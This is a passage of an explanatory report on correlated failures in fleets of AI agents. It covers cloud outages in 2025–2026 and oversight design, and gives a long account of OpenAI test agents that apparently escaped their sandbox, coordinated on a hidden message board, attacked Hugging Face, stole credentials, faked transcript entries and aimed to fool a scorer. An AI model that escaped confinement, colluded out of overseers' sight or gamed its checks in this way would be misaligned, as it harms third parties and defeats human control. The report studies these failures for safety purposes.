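| One agent and an outside test | 20 | 20 |
| Five agents vote, then an outside test | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding a few agents is worthwhile when their mistakes are mostly unrelated, as arithmetic slips may be. If the agents are copies of one model, a single agent with this test does better than 13 agents voting. Once five agents are voting, adding the test removes more errors than adding eight more agents, in both columns. Reviewers spend time on the test only when it raises an alarm.

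A program can check an answer only if someone knows what to test. It can check that a refund is below the limit, but not whether a customer's unusual complaint justifies one. It will also accept a wrong answer if whoever wrote it misread the refund policy the same way the agents did.

People are most useful for these cases and for actions that nobody can undo. They should check some unanimous answers as well as close votes. With five copies of one model, reviewing only the 3–2 splits would mean about 13 reviews per 1,000 steps, and these would include fewer than one of the 21.7 errors. In the formula, nearly all the other errors are unanimous. Reviewers should choose unanimous answers partly by how much harm a mistake could do and partly at random, and they should read the order and the customer's message before they see how the agents voted.

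## The AWS and Cloudflare outages of 2025

A program that compares refunds with the order record does not share the agents' blind spots, but it may share their cloud provider, and reviewers may need the same provider to sign in. In each of two outages in late 2025, a single fault disrupted many services and locked out people who needed to manage them. On 20 October, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, lost the address of a database that many of its own services depend on. On 18 November, Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks, sent a faulty file to its whole network. Both companies published detailed reports on what went wrong.

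### How AWS lost the address of its database

Programs find a service on the internet through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, spreads requests over a changing set of machines, so software keeps its DNS records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly makes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, write the plans into the records. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails.

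In the Northern Virginia region, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began updating the records, but it ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
3. The second Enactor then began deleting plans much older than its own. At the same moment, the first one reached DynamoDB's main record and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was by now out of date.
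4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the main record.
5. With the plan in use gone, no Enactor could apply another, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, or 6:48 a.m. UTC on the 20th. New connections to DynamoDB failed immediately for customers and for AWS's own services. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Pacific.

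The three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a data centre, but they all wrote to the same record. In this case redundancy made the fault possible, because it let one Enactor overwrite another's plan. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would probably have prevented the overwrite.

The disruption lasted almost 12 hours after the repair because the fault had started a cascade. AWS's server-rental service, EC2, uses a management program that holds a lease on each physical machine and has to check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases began to expire when it failed. Servers already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to restore that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue.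 Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the program, and every machine had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

New servers then had to wait for their network settings. AWS's automated health checks began using some of these servers too early, so they marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal. OpenAI had a similar problem on 23 July 2026, when an infrastructure provider's automatic defences against attacks disrupted its traffic again after an initial recovery.

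The AI search company Perplexity went down in the AWS outage, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. An agent that saved its progress in DynamoDB, or needed a new server for each task, would have stopped too, but an agent on a server that was already running might have continued.

### One file on every machine

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists the features of a request it should consider. Cloudflare makes a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bots change their methods quickly.

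Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The query that builds the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned many features more than once. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed when it read the file.

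Visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages at about 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, independently recorded failures from about 11:30. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. ChatGPT was among the services that the outage disrupted, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*

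Cloudflare has data centres in hundreds of cities, so a fire in one would have done little damage, but identical replicas give no protection against a fault that reaches all of them.

Cloudflare also had some diversity, because some customers still used an older version of its traffic software. That version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away real visitors. This failure was probably harder to notice than an error page.

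Engineers took more than two hours to become confident of the cause. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's public status page, which ran entirely outside its network, coincidentally went down too. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed responses by using a lot of processor time on error reports.

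### Locked out of the controls

In both outages, customers lost access to tools they would have used to respond.

| | AWS, 19–20 October (Pacific time) | Cloudflare, 18 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Many sign-ins failed from 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. | The dashboard mostly worked, but most users could not log in between 11:30 and 13:10, and many had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30 |
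| Logins to customers' own systems | The service that issues temporary credentials had errors until 1:19 a.m., and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. | Most new logins through Cloudflare failed until 13:05 |
| Support and information | Customers could not open, read or update support cases from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | The status page went down, by coincidence |
| What still worked | Servers that were already running | Sessions that users had already opened |

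AWS's support centre switched to another region during the outage, as planned. But it relied on a separate system for information about customers' accounts. The support centre was designed to bypass that system if it didn't respond. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, which led the support centre to turn away legitimate customers. A backup plan for a monitor has to cover wrong responses as well as missing ones.

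Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, the company's tool for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down, so customers who were not already logged in could not reach the dashboard, even though it was mostly working. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, describes this as a circular dependency. Cloudflare's security systems had also kept staff from tools they needed to fix the outage.

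For the company with forty agents, the AWS sign-in failure would have lasted 94 minutes. If the agents worked around the clock on servers that were already running, they would attempt about 390 actions in that time. Many of those actions would fail without DynamoDB, but an agent that needed only an outside payments company could keep issuing refunds. A reviewer who noticed a problem might be unable to sign in to shut down the agent's server. Agents that keep acting while reviewers are locked out are more dangerous than an outage that stops both, which mainly delays the company's work.

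### When the model provider or gateway fails

Agents also stop when they cannot reach their model. On 29 September 2026, errors affected Claude's apps, Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) puts the start at 14:00 UTC, though the first notice came at 14:21. Existing conversations mostly worked again after 14:36, but a second fault still kept many users from signing in or starting agent sessions. Most services had recovered by 14:59.

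Operators could read the status notices, and retrying a request sometimes worked. NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage* reported that Anthropic listed its Console, where business customers manage their accounts, as degraded but not down. Customers who were already signed in may therefore have been able to withdraw an agent's access. Anthropic asked users not to sign out and warned that some messages from that hour might not have been saved, which could leave gaps in the record of what an agent had been told.

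A gateway gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, and can switch to another model when one fails. But the gateway can fail too. OpenRouter (2026), which runs one, was down for 38 minutes on 17 February 2026 and 35 minutes on 19 February. A store of customers' access keys, run by an outside company, dropped its connections and came back empty. OpenRouter then had to look up every key in its main database, which could not keep up. At the worst point on the first day, 80 to 90% of requests failed.

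Many requests to OpenRouter failed with the message "User not found", so some operators spent the outage checking valid API keys. OpenRouter first blamed an attack that happened at the same time, and the same fault recurred two days later. The company has since corrected the error message and limited how many lookups can reach the database at once.

Some outages affect people but not agents. OpenAI described one in which restarts of an identity database stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer platform, while the models kept answering requests from software. According to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, OpenAI's usage dashboards failed for about 46 minutes on 1 December 2026 while its models worked normally. Later that day, most of its hosted code reviews and security reviews for private projects had higher error rates than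 usual.

A fault in one model can also disable a monitor while the agents it watches keep running. On 3 September 2026, errors affected several of Anthropic's Opus models but not its Sonnet model, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside. A company that used Opus to monitor Sonnet agents would have lost only the monitor. It could guard against this by blocking risky actions until the monitor responds.

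### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a release automatically if errors rose. It did not apply these safeguards to configuration files like the one that failed in November. On 5 December 2025, another configuration change spread within seconds and disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

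Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the company was releasing most configuration changes in stages too. Its machines now keep the last working file if they cannot read a new one. If they have no old file, they let traffic through without a bot score. By Cloudflare's own assessment, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

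Letting traffic through makes sense for a website that would otherwise be offline. A company should not let refunds through when its monitor fails, because it may not get the money back. It could let the coding agents continue in their test environment while the refund agents wait.

Staged release also delays urgent security updates, and the length of the delay depends on the fault. Suppose the company gives a new prompt to two of its forty agents, and the prompt causes a harmful error in 1% of actions. The two agents take about 12 actions in an hour, so the chance of at least one error is about 12%. In a day they take 300, and the chance rises to 95%. The company would notice at once if the prompt crashed the agents, but it would need to wait about a day for the rarer error to appear, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

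Staged release would probably not have prevented the AWS outage. The flaw had been in the system unnoticed until an unlikely delay triggered it.

### Separating what can fail

AWS limited the damage by dividing its services into regions. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. A company could similarly run half of its agents in one region, half in another and the monitor in a third.

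But regions can have hidden connections. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not use their usual AWS credentials to run queries on Redshift, AWS's service for analysing data, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia. Some sign-ins to the AWS dashboard also failed outside Virginia. A company can look for such connections by cutting off one region in a test and checking whether the monitor and the stop controls still work elsewhere.

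Cloudflare has begun to divide its customers in a similar way. It now runs independent copies of its service for running customers' programs, with different groups of customers on different copies, and changes reach free customers first. The equivalent for agents would be to try a change first on those that can do the least harm.

### What a second provider adds

A second model provider can keep agents working when the first one fails, if the two do not fail together. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for only 13 minutes a year. If their outages have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for two monitors gives about four and a half hours, which is still far less than 44 hours but 21 times as long as 13 minutes.

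Nobody knows how strongly outages at different AI providers are correlated. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and the chatbot Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, a fault at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

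Anthropic may have been one of them, since it rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). But no company has confirmed that the outages were connected. The AI Downside suggests that users who left one failing service may also have overloaded another. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several providers and still had problems, which it attributed to the faults at Grok and Claude (International Business Times, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*).

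A backup also needs enough spare capacity. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI lost one of several copies of a database during routine maintenance. The remaining copies could not handle the extra load, and repeated requests from other services added to it. At the peak, about 18% of requests failed. A company that relies on a second provider should therefore agree in advance how much traffic it can send there.

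A company that keeps a second model as a backup also needs separate credentials for it and a way of switching that does not depend on the first provider. It needs to test the agents' prompts and monitors with the second model, which may respond differently to the same instructions. If an agent's work can wait an hour, pausing it may be safer than switching to a model the company has hardly tested.

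### A stop outside the shared system

Reviewers should be able to stop agents without signing in to the cloud, gateway or model provider that the agents use. For example, each agent could have a credential that expires after ten minutes unless a small program on a separate system renews it. If reviewers switch that program off, the agents lose access to refunds within ten minutes, even if nobody can reach their servers. In the 94-minute AWS example, the fleet would take at most about 42 more actions instead of 390. This works only if the refund system can check the credentials during the outage.

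The renewal program would be a shared component too. If it failed, all forty agents would stop, and they might all request new credentials when it came back, much as AWS had to restore its leases all at once. When credentials expired in Redshift, its automation tried to replace the servers, but EC2 could not supply new ones, and some customers' systems remained unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Renewals should therefore happen at different times for different agents, and an agent whose credential expires should wait instead of trying to rebuild itself.

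People also need backup access when the normal login fails. During the November outage, Cloudflare customers who already had an API access token could still make changes. A company could keep such a token for emergencies and restrict it to stopping agents, so that a thief could do less with it. Cloudflare has since given its own staff backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026.

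### Would many small providers do better?

After the AWS outage, engineers debated whether to use several regions or leave public clouds altogether, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025). A good argument for staying is that a large provider can afford specialists, spare equipment and repeated testing that a small one cannot, so it may fail less often. Cloudflare described the November outage as its worst since 2019, and a company that built its own system might well have had more downtime over those six years.

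Size does not guarantee this, though. A monitoring service counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in 90 days but classed only one as major, according to International Business Times.

Even if the large provider has better average uptime, the company has to consider how many agents fail at once. Suppose its staff can do the urgent work of four stopped agents by hand. Suppose also that the large provider is down nine hours a year, and that each small provider is down 18 hours a year, independently of the others.

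| Arrangement for forty agents | Agent-hours lost a year | Agent-hours that staff cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| One large provider | 360 | 324 |
| Four small providers, ten agents each | 720 | About 433 |
| Ten small providers, four agents each | 720 | About 7 |

With ten small providers, the agents are down twice as much in total, but staff can nearly always cover for them. With four providers, each outage stops ten agents, so the company has more downtime and staff still cannot cover for them. Dividing agents among less reliable providers therefore helps only if each group is small enough for staff to cover. Ten providers would also mean ten contracts, ten sets of credentials and more ways for an attacker to get in. If the small providers all rented space in the same data centre, their outages would not be independent.

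Uptime figures also don't show whether anyone could control the agents. When OpenAI's login system failed but its models kept working, the models counted as available. A company should separately record how long its agents could act while its monitor or stop controls were unavailable. Two providers with the same uptime could differ greatly on this measure, and a provider with slightly more downtime might be safer if its outages also stopped the agents.

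## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet, and they found a way out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. During the outages of 2025, many customers could not reach the tools they needed to control their systems. OpenAI's staff could reach the misbehaving agents, but they let one run continue and did not notice what later runs were doing until the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

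The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many ran for several days. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

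### What the separate agents shared

The sandboxes kept the agents' files and programs apart, but the agents still had a lot in common.

| Shared component | How it connected the agents |
|---|---|
| Model weights | About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training history | OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents |
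| Package server | The sandboxes fetched software from one server, where agents could see traces of each other's requests and leave notes |
| Credential | Until early July, many research workloads used the same login to that server |
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so many agents got stuck in the same way |

The notes began two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a request on the package server. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already allowed them to write to the server, so they did not have to break into anything. The research model went through part of its training while this message board existed. OpenAI later found that in one of the model's training runs the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the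 same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

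Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But the test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either their estimate is too high or models have sometimes got the right string in a way the creators did not intend.

After the package server failed, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and replaced the server. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had a new message board. Removing the credential had not isolated the agents, because they could all reach the new server, and the ordinary permissions for installing software were enough to leave a message.

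A sandbox that would contain almost every agent in isolation can give little protection when the agents can communicate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the agents are isolated, about one gets out on average. If the first to get out can tell the others how, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 get out, for an average of about 840.

### How the investigators counted the agents

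OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine what the agents had done: METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

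The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to get the answers, as is commonly said. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they believed that an automated judge would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check.

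The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from 1.2 million entries on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the collection of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agent that wrote each one, finding 99. They conclude that the agents in the collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a share of about 95%.

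Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them and checked only a selection themselves. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. The figure of 700 comes from such a reading and is an estimate that people have not verified.

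The records were not fully reliable either, because about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had faked. The faked entries the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but a better fake would have been harder to find.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they write that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded to the warnings, so the account of the missed alerts comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

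### A common cause or a spreading idea

Seven hundred agents could have misbehaved together for two reasons. They had the same model, the same kind of task and the same obstacle, so each might have misbehaved without any contact with the others. They also read one another's messages, so a few could have led the rest to misbehave. Isolating the agents would stop an idea from spreading, but each agent with an impossible task would still look for a way to cheat.

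Some of the evidence suggests a common cause. The agent that started the main board on 8 July did not know that others had started another about five hours earlier. The following evening, an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board, and about five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently.

The idea of mailboxes also spread between agents. One agent later looked at another's mailbox, decided to adopt the convention and made its own. The attack seems to have grown in a similar way. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved when one of them announced on 11 July that a way into Hugging Face worked. Within hours, more than 90% were. The announcement can't have been the whole cause, because the agents that read it were already trying to fool the scorer, but it clearly affected when they joined and probably whether they joined.

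The agents' stated reasons do not settle the question. The analysis agents examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and often labelled each with several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
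| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all the agents had a motive that came from the test itself, and only a minority mentioned other agents. But an agent that joined for its own reasons may still have learned from a message that joining was possible. One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

An agent's model seems to have affected whether it joined the attack. Of the agents whose transcripts mentioned the board, 1,074 ran on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol agents made up 5% of the 700 attackers, about 29% of those Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model's agents. Both groups could read the same messages. These figures are rough, though, and the two groups may have had different tasks, working times or starting dates.

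The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so their data cannot separate the two causes much further. Nobody has published how many agents with impossible tasks never found the board, or what those agents did instead. Most of the agents that found it were already looking for a way to cheat, which may make the messages look more persuasive than they were. The exact prompt is another possible common cause, but OpenAI has not published it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues say only that the instructions told agents to use the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

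An experiment could show more clearly whether the July messages were the main cause of the attacks. OpenAI could give the research model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a copy of the messages, in a sandbox that has been shown to be secure. If agents with impossible tasks attacked outside systems just as often without the messages, the messages would not be the main cause. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model.

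### Misbehaviour that depends on the situation

The July agents were trying to pass a test, and as far as anyone has found, they had no hidden goal that they pursued wherever they were. Many arguments about dangerous AI concern systems with such a goal. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, argues that misbehaviour without one can also be dangerous. Anderson's reason is that a situation that leads one copy of a model to misbehave is likely to affect the other copies in the same way, so a large group of agents that had behaved well until then could go wrong at almost the same time.

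He describes two ways this could happen. A bad idea could pass from agent to agent, or many agents could meet the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's shared code, even if they never message each other. If he is right, a company that wants to show that a fleet is safe would have to show how its model behaves in the situations its agents share, as well as showing that the model has no lasting hidden goal. Anderson adds this to the reasons for choosing monitors from another model family.

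He acknowledges that such failures are less dangerous than a group of agents that had been plotting all along. He also cites a study which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now. His article appeared on the same day as the two investigations, so he wrote without their figures. The finding that more than 90% of established board users joined the attack supports his claim that misbehaviour can be strongly correlated, but it doesn't support any particular explanation for the correlation.

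The problem may not be confined to OpenAI. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs, though that incident seems to have been less serious. He suspects that both companies train their models to assist other agents, which could make the models too ready to follow a group.

### The agent that declined

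Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

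Agents could also restrain each other through messages. One asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get in), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents might have stopped the attack if one had objected to it as a whole and the group had been in the habit of heeding objections.

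No agent reported the attack to a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it because no user was present to receive a message. The agent that declined to take part therefore reduced the number of attackers by one but did not alert OpenAI.

A simple reporting channel for agents might have helped. If only the few agents that considered alerting someone had done so, OpenAI would have received three to six reports. OpenAI's new escalation plan covers warnings from automated monitors and employees but does not mention reports from agents. Such a channel could not replace a monitor, because copies of one model may all keep quiet for the same reason, and an agent might send false reports. But it would need little staff time if agents sent reports as rarely as they considered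 alerting someone in July.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents or discover what they were doing.

| Date | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Interpretation: the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
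| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | A decision to stop: on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Interpretation: OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests without understanding the board's importance |
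| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Coverage: no monitor warned the researchers |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Speed: OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The gap in coverage came from how OpenAI divided its monitoring. It already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but used them mostly on agents that helped its staff write code. It monitored research runs less, even when the agents in them were practising break-ins. If OpenAI had allocated monitoring by expected harm, these agents would have been near the top of the list, unless the company was confident that the sandbox would contain them.

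OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability and a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden it. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production prompt and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the test's infrastructure. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself. They also don't distinguish filters, which change what an agent can do, from monitors that only read the agent's reasoning and alert staff. OpenAI could have kept such a monitor running without distorting the measurement.

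A small random sample of transcripts might have revealed the board. If 20,000 agents were running and 1,200 of them used it, a sample of 49 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,200. Finding the board early would have been harder. Only 76 agents had posted six hours after the first message, so the same chance would have required about 790 transcripts. If 93% of those 76 agents had unsolved tasks, sampling only from such tasks could have reduced the number to about 185. A monitoring model could read that many, but it would still have to recognise that the messages were a problem.

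People saw the alert of 27 June and interpreted much of it correctly. They linked the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One possible reason is that attacks look normal in a test of hacking skill, so responders may not have checked whether the agents were attacking the right target.

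This knowledge seems to have been lost. According to OpenAI, when the server failed eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed. They treated the event as a security flaw in a server and fixed it thoroughly. But the tasks were still impossible, and the model had already learned to leave notes for other agents. A better repair would have required someone to ask why the agents tried to get administrator access.

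No overseer at OpenAI stopped the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process probably stopped them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because OpenAI took a week after the attack to discover who was responsible.

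The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. This material was enough, so no agent had to persuade them of anything.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but they had come close to being able to. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, and the next day they found credentials that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face.

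Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had no single tool that could find and stop every run of a given model or test, and it is now building one.

### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

OpenAI now wants reasoning monitors on every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

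The duty to pause is the most important of these changes because a run now stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June it continued unless someone saw a good reason to stop it. If the new rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

It is less certain that the rule would have worked on 27 June, because responders who regard hacking as normal in a hacking test could have called the alarm false and let the run continue. OpenAI is therefore defining which behaviours must lead to a response. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised contact between agents, both of which had happened by 27 June. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. The decision to restart matters as much as the decision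 to pause, because OpenAI stopped the tests in early July and the attack followed within days of the restart.

How much the rule would disrupt work depends on the monitor's false alarm rate, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly pages staff about one in 1,000 of them each day. If each page takes half an hour to check, the 20 pages take ten hours of work a day. At a rate of one in 100, checking would take 100 hours a day, and staff would have to pause a lot of harmless research because they could not check every alarm in time. Pausing agents is safer than letting them continue while alarms go unchecked, but the company would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

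A real incident could also set off hundreds of alarms at once. If staff handled each alarm separately, they would fall behind, much as Waymo's assistants did. But if they saw that the alarms came from one test, they could stop all the agents with a single decision, provided the new shutdown tool works.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is based on the company's own test after the event, which nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed. OpenAI had used the incident to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do better on this incident than on a new one. A fairer test would use planted misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen, and would include a report of the false alarms.

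An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in.

Another weakness of reasoning monitors is that they need agents to reason openly. In July the agents wrote plainly about cheating, and although many wanted to alter the record of their actions, the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. But Anderson warns that if a company trains models against a grader that punishes bad behaviour, while the behaviour still earns rewards, the models may learn to do it less visibly. OpenAI plans to use more such graders in training, so it will need to check whether its monitors still catch what they caught before.

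### Layers that do not fail together

OpenAI's other main remedy is to add independent layers of control. The agents had no direct connection to the internet in July, but they could reach a server that had one, and a flaw in that server was enough for them to get out. Risky code will now run in stronger sandboxes, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI is designing both on the assumption that agents may take over any single machine or service.

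But if one administrator account can change both sets of network limits, an agent that steals it needs no second flaw. This is a practical concern, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July were in a store that held credentials for both infrastructure and security monitoring. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. It should also keep the credentials for the monitor and the shutdown tool where no research workload can reach them.

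OpenAI also intends to have its own models attack its research systems regularly, to find weaknesses before other agents do. A copy of the model under test is a good attacker because it will probably try what the other copies would. But the next model may find a way out that this one missed, so OpenAI would have to repeat the attack with each new model before giving thousands of copies a task that some of them cannot solve.

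## Finding shared causes before deployment, from nuclear plants to AI agents

OpenAI is adding independent layers of control after an attack, while owners of nuclear plants have to look for shared weaknesses before a plant opens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum design criteria for water-cooled plants. Under General Design Criterion 5, reactors at the same site may share safety equipment only if the owner can show that sharing will not significantly impair what the equipment does. If one reactor has an accident, the equipment must still allow an orderly shutdown and cooldown of the others.

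A reactor owner who wants to share equipment has to justify sharing it. With AI agents, a company usually puts them all on one model and one login because that is cheaper, and somebody then has to argue for separating them. The company could apply the reactor owner's test by asking whether, if ten refund agents go wrong, reviewers can still stop the other thirty with the equipment all forty share.

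### One flood and thirteen generators

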